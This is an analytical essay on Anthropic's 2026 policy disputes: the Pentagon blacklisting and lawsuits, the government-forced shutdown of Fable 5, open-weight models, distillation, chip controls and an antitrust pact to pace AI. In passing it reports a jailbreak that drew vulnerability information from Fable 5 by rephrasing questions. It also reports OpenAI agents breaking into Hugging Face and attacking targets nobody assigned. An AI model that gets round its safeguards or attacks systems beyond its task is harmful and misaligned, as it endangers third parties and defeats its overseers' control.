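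Suppose the industry captures any given regulator with probability c. With one regulator, every review is compromised with probability c. With k independent regulators and random assignment, any one review is still compromised with probability c, but the probability that all reviews are compromised falls to cᵏ. If c is 20% and there are five regulators, that is about 0.03%. Competition also lets the government compare evaluators and notice one that never finds a problem when others do.

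These benefits depend on who chooses the regulator. If developers choose their own, the private regulators compete for customers by being lenient, as evaluators do when developers can shop among them. Random assignment prevents this, but it also removes much of the competition, because regulators no longer win business by being better. Hassabis's plan would have neither random assignment nor competition, since it sets up a single body, and the industry would pay for most of it.

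Private regulators would still need a single agency to license them, rate them and act on what they find, and a company could concentrate its lobbying there. Anthropic's safeguards would restrain an overly aggressive agency by making it go to court and limiting the grounds on which it can act, but none of them would force an agency friendly to the companies to act. The main check on inaction is the evaluators' duty to publish, which would at least let outsiders see which warnings the agency had ignored.

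## When the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice. In February and March it blacklisted the company for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models. That dispute shows what Anthropic was prepared to lose to keep those limits. In June, the month Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, officials forced it to take its two most powerful models offline, which shows how such a power can work in practice.

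### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two.

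On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. He argued that no frontier model was reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also warned that the government may legally buy records such as people's movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

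On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military work. The formal designation followed within a week. Congress had written the law behind it to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems, and no administration had used the designation against an American company before.

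### What the refusal put at risk

The $200 million agreement was the smaller part of the potential loss. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of bans could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the bans. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design company Figma, which had built features for federal agencies on Claude, warned its investors about the dispute.

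Amodei had sounded much calmer in a CBS interview just after the ban, calling the impact "fairly small" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*). He was describing a designation that covered only defence contracts, whereas the court estimate assumed Anthropic could do no business with any federal agency or defence contractor. A chief executive also has reason to reassure customers on television and to stress the damage in a lawsuit.

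OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over “Supply Chain Risk” Blacklist* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes three red lines on military AI in the deal, but Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but the work took longer because so many systems relied on it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report from early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

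This counts against the theory of a race to the top, because a very large customer punished Anthropic for its safety practice and competitors took the business. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "never raised" its concerns.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The table draws on the district court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

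| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Emergency request | Granted on March 26 | Denied on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

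Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Two days after writing the memo, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Agencies also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

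The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

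Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, as Anthropic conceded, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

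The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, but not to enforce the wider bans. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to revisit the September decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

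### Whether the refusal proves sincerity

A company that gives up money for a principle probably believes in it, unless the principle pays. Suppose refusing costs a company C in lost contracts, and costs it a further L if the government retaliates, which happens with probability q. If refusing also brings in G from customers and staff who admire the decision, a company that cares only about money will still refuse when

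G > C + q × L

For Anthropic, C was up to $100 million a year. If the company thought a blacklisting would cost $3 billion and had a 50% chance of happening, G would have had to exceed $1.6 billion. Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so G would have had to be about 18% of that, and few executives would count on so much goodwill.

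Some of the goodwill was real. Employees of OpenAI and Google, the people an AI company most wants to hire, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. G should also include the staff who would have left if Anthropic had given in, since the company said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. The first recorded reaction among business customers, however, was fear.

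Sales figures can't settle the question. The same newsletter reports annualized revenue of more than $65 billion in July, up $56 billion from seven months earlier. A gain or loss of $1.6 billion would be less than 3% of that growth, too little to detect. Executives who expected such growth in February may also have found the threat less frightening than outsiders did.

Anthropic might have been bluffing, but it kept both limits for months after it was blacklisted, even after OpenAI had taken its place, which would be strange for a bluff. The refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which required little sacrifice. Amodei's claim that the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party is weaker evidence, because the figure is his own and the decision pleased a government that was also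 a customer.

Anthropic's sincerity about weapons and surveillance does not show why it wants frontier AI laws. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company partly because it supported AI regulation. If he was right, its lobbying also hurt the company, but the retaliation Lin found was for its criticism of military policy. Amodei also told CBS that Congress should eventually set the limits on military AI. Such a law would hold OpenAI to something like Anthropic's terms and remove the disadvantage Anthropic suffered by keeping them alone, so it would serve both Anthropic's principles and its business.

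### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It was a version of Mythos, the company's powerful hacking model, with safeguards meant to make it fit for general use. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that rephrasing a question was enough to make Fable reveal information about software vulnerabilities.

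*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

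Just after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The legal basis was export control law, whose "deemed export" rule treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the approval requirement also covered its own foreign employees, so it had taken both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

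Jassy's call was probably not the only cause. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* attributes the warnings to six companies. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the longer list had damaged officials' trust.

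Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other available models could produce the same information. Officials replied that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. On July 10, Fortune reported in a headline that a British agency had found that OpenAI's latest model probably had similar weaknesses. This finding supports Anthropic's complaint that it was singled out.

The company's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Fable was back by July 2, after less than three weeks offline.

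Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access in an evening. Fortune expected some to move toward domestic models, though it added that Europe had no real alternative. At a G7 summit that week, with Trump present, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The shutdown was probably too short to make many customers leave, and Anthropic's July revenue shows no sign that they did. Foreign banks and ministries may still consider it when choosing a supplier for the next ten years.

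### Approval powers without a procedure

Both episodes are strong evidence that Anthropic had not captured the federal government. A company that controlled its regulator would not get just 90 minutes' notice. The episodes don't show whether Anthropic had tried to capture it, or how much influence the company had in Sacramento. Anthropic did have some leverage in Washington because agencies wanted its technology. The National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude.

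Lutnick's letter worked much like the licence that Altman had proposed in 2023, except that it applied to one company. It came ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress had not designed for public AI systems, and courts had previously treated published code as protected speech.

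Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and it was the first company whose model the government blocked. This weakens the claim that the leading company can safely campaign for such powers because the government will use them against other companies. The company that releases the most capable model is the most likely to alarm officials, and in June that was Anthropic.

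The case also shows why rivals might lobby an agency that has no set procedure. If a phone call led to a three-week shutdown that moved 1% of Anthropic's business to a competitor, that competitor would gain about $27 million in sales, based on Anthropic's May revenue rate of $47 billion a year. Amazon only partly fits this example, since it builds its own models but had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy may simply have been worried, and nobody has shown that he wanted the ban.

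Regulators also need warnings like Amazon's, because other AI companies are among the few organisations able to find such flaws quickly. Under a sound procedure, a company could report a flaw, but someone else would have to confirm it, and competing models would then be tested for the same problem. Officials instead reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no fix is known. If they are right, every company would fail that standard, and officials could choose which one to punish.

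If a jailbreak really did let criminals attack hospitals or banks, waiting weeks for a hearing could be disastrous. Anthropic's own framework allows for emergencies, while also providing for appeals and equal treatment of equally capable models. But a new law with those protections would not have stopped Lutnick, who used existing export controls. Congress would also have to limit those older powers, or officials in a hurry could keep using them.

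## Open-weight models and chip exports

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's letter in June 2026. Moonshot AI could not have done that with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals Fable on key benchmarks, according to DW. K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights.

Anthropic wants the most capable open-weight models to pass the same mandatory safety tests as its own. It also wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on Claude's answers. All three policies would hurt companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, so they fit the critics' theory of regulatory capture better than SB 53 did.

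### Safety and price

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, ban suspicious users and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Once someone downloads a model, the refusal training is the only one of these safeguards left, and a user with modest computing power can usually undo it by training the model further.

An evaluator therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do after someone has removed its safeguards. Let a be the harm that people could do with a model's unprotected abilities, and s the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. The remaining risk is

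r = a × (1 − s)

Suppose a closed model's safeguards prevent 95% of the harm and an open model's prevent none. The closed model could then be 20 times as dangerous without its safeguards and still pass the same test. A rule that applied this test to both would block open models much earlier, even if nobody meant to favour closed ones. The earlier block would be justified if the 95% figure were accurate, but developers can overestimate their safeguards, as the Fable jailbreak suggested.

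Mistakes are also harder to correct. If tests missed a danger, Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but people can keep the old one.

The same freedom keeps prices low, because any company with suitable computers can usually offer an open model, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers the small difference in knowledge "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". On those figures, a startup that spends $1 million a year on a closed model could spend $50,000 to $100,000 on an open one instead. The 98% is a guess, but Anthropic has a lot to gain from anything that keeps such models off the market.

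### What LeCun and Sacks alleged

Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that warnings of catastrophe would lead governments to regulate open-source AI out of existence. After Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for cyber-espionage with very little human direction, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied in November 2025 by renewing his charge. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

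The spies had used a closed model, so the case would be an odd choice for a campaign against open ones. It showed that a closed model's safeguards can fail, but also that the company running the model can notice the misuse and stop it. Nobody could have done that if the group had downloaded a model and run it privately. LeCun was right to be wary of a company's account of its own product, and several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. But even if the report was exaggerated, that would not show that Anthropic wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

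David Sacks, then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a more specific accusation on the All-In podcast in July 2026, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He argued that people who called Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He pointed out that American developers can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sending data to China. He also said that the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor had both built on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5.

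Sacks had a better case here than he did against SB 53, because a ban would actually hurt startups. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a finding that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Sequoia thinks most American AI startups use Chinese open weights in their products. A count of adaptations doesn't measure how many customers use them, but a ban would clearly force many small companies to rebuild their products or buy from a closed lab.

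American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, partly because of accusations Anthropic had made. Sacks did not show that Anthropic had asked for the restrictions.

### The open letter and Amodei's answer

Kimi K3's low price and strong performance set off the dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the closed-model companies with the most to gain from restrictions, had not signed.

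Google and OpenAI signed the letter that weekend. Amazon followed, though the head of its cloud business said parts of it needed "further definition" (How, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models*). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

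The signatories argued that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let outsiders find flaws. They conceded that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders therefore need equally capable models.

Many of them had a commercial interest too. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, cloud companies can rent out the computers, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund startups that build on open models. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the effort, had called Chinese open models "excellent".

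OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its intentions. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The letter committed OpenAI to nothing, and by signing it the company avoided the criticism that Anthropic received.

Amodei answered in a July 27 post on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

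| | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Who benefits from wide access | Defenders | Quite possibly attackers, above all in biology |
| Safety tests | Research and testing by a broad community, with no call for compulsory tests | Compulsory before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |
| Copying from closed models | Targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying | The same, with government action to deter large-scale copying |
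| Chips | More computing power for startups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |

The second row contains the main disagreement about risk. The signatories base their argument on software, where people who find a flaw can often fix it and distribute the fix quickly. Amodei bases his on biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Each side has chosen the field that supports its case. Amodei wants tests to settle the question, but a test can only measure what a model helps an attacker do, not how quickly hospitals would respond.

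### How far a testing law could reach

Recent measurements support the concern about hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. With that lag, anyone could expect to download a comparable model by October or November. Concern about biological weapons depends more on forecasts.

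The overall gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The leading laboratories also have unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer.

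When open-weight models lag only slightly behind closed ones, the safety argument for restricting them is stronger, because dangerous abilities soon become available to everyone. Companies that sell closed models also have more commercial reason to want restrictions, because their customers have a cheap substitute.

Anthropic has proposed measures narrower than a ban on open models. Its June framework exempts small developers, and Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. He also mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which might make open models safer. Anthropic had backed the same kind of testing in a Massachusetts bill, which would have required independent tests every six months, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed a version of the bill without those tests.

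But American law cannot make Moonshot submit Kimi K4, or a later model, to an American evaluator. If Moonshot refused, officials could either let American companies use an untested model, which would defeat the law's purpose, or forbid its use, which Amodei himself calls useless against attackers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States did not yet have detailed standards for its own.

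Amodei answers that testing would have to be global and include China, whose government also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without such an agreement, the burden would fall mainly on American companies that publish open models and on American users of Chinese ones such as Kimi, which a criminal could still download abroad. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the concern about cyberattacks credible but similarly warns that restricting access may favour large companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

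Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Laboratories commonly use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service restrict using it to build a competitor.

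Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is better training material than the answer alone.

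Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post gives only totals and one approximate prompt, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, Just Security reports.

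In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that the six companies now accused had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that awareness does not mean the government directed the extraction, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

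Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but not during the period the agencies gave. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on June 9, less than seven weeks before K3's success prompted the open letter, and was offline for nearly three of those weeks. Moonshot had time to use Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but hardly enough to build the model on them.

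There is good evidence that copying took place, but weaker evidence that it explains most of China's progress. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total Anthropic reported. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

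The safety argument about distillation is also weaker than the commercial one. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from any open model, whether or not its developer copied from Claude. Distillation mostly adds to the danger by making capable models arrive sooner and cost less, which is also how it hurts Anthropic's sales. Axios reports that critics also question Anthropic's standing to accuse others, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

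Closing fraudulent accounts is a proportionate remedy because it barely affects honest competitors. The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Sanctions on the finished models would reach much further. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on models that developers had built independently. It could also cast suspicion on American products, because Western laboratories now distill Chinese models too, according to Sequoia Capital. That suspicion would benefit closed-model companies, including OpenAI and Google, which both signed the letter against sweeping restrictions.

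### Chips for China

Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls more consistently than for almost any other policy. In March 2025 it urged the White House to strengthen them, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). That December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control.

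Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, conceded that China had plenty of energy and talent. In 2024, China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and were probably made in around a hundred times the quantity. Chhabra wanted the US government to keep denying China both Nvidia's newest chips and the somewhat older H200.

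Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote in July that this danger doesn't depend on whether the model is open, and that the most dangerous model might go secretly to the Chinese army. He considers chip controls the most direct protection because, under the scaling laws, a country with less computing power cannot build the stronger model.

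In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure. He argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had strong reasons to object, since China had provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in its previous financial year. His argument is still plausible, and TechRadar also describes Chinese substitutes as a long-term threat to Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Chhabra replies that China intends to become independent of American chips in any case, and that buying them gives it time to do so.

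Anthropic stands to gain from the controls as well. They hold back its Chinese competitors, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to American buyers, of which Anthropic is one of the largest. But Anthropic was also lobbying against the interests of Nvidia, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Six days after Chhabra testified, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. Nvidia had more influence on that decision than Anthropic did, or at least got more of what it wanted.

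Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from DeepSeek, a company they restrict. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The three-month gap is evidence that the controls don't work. Anthropic attributes the gap to smuggling and distillation, and argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. TechRadar argues nearly the opposite, that distillation gets around the controls because someone else has already paid for the expensive computation.

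Anthropic's explanation risks making its theory impossible to refute, because a wide gap could count as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that China cheats. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he and Anthropic are right, the gap should widen as detection improves, which offers a way to test the explanation. In December, three months after the agencies' advisory, it was too early to tell whether this was happening.

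Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments is reasonable, but the controls are broader than the danger he describes, because they also restrict Chinese companies that want to build shopping assistants or translate films. A narrower rule would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train either a translation model or a targeting system, and an American official can't inspect a data centre in Shenzhen.

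Anthropic has itself accepted some of the cost of this policy. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra said no other frontier company had gone that far. Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, a figure that is unconfirmed. If it was $300 million a year, the loss was about 4% of the company's annualized revenue in October 2025. The ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude, so it may have offset part of the loss by giving Anthropic some protection from competitors.

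## The request for an antitrust exemption in September 2026

Chip controls and action against copying hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing down the leading American companies too, including Anthropic. He wanted them to agree on limits to how fast they improve their models. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law, so he also asked the government to make some of this cooperation legal. This request to let competitors restrict their output together fits Stigler's theory of regulation better than anything else Anthropic has asked for.

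### What would slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

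The Future of Life Institute had already called for a six-month pause in training in 2023. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Altman had also said on a podcast after the July attack, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

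By pacing, Amodei does not mean that training should stop. Companies would go on improving their models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models.
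- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them of its competitors. The antitrust difficulty lies in coordination among companies, and Amodei called some of this coordination "legally challenging". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

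The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by that night, Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint slowdown looks very much like one.

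A good motive might not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers could not be sure that a court would agree.

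A company that slows down on its own takes no such risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. As an example between these extremes, Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other companies stop work on similar models until the danger is dealt with.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk |
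|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

A pause that binds the companies needs commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which are also evidence of an agreement. Even a Justice Department that supported the pause could not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, and a defendant that lost would pay three times the damage it caused.

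Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which they say reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and uses no leaked documents. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. Two days after the essay, Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

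Stan points out that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs still have to show that the executives promised one another to slow down, because executives can agree that everyone should slow down without making that promise. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate the dollar value of improvements that were never made.

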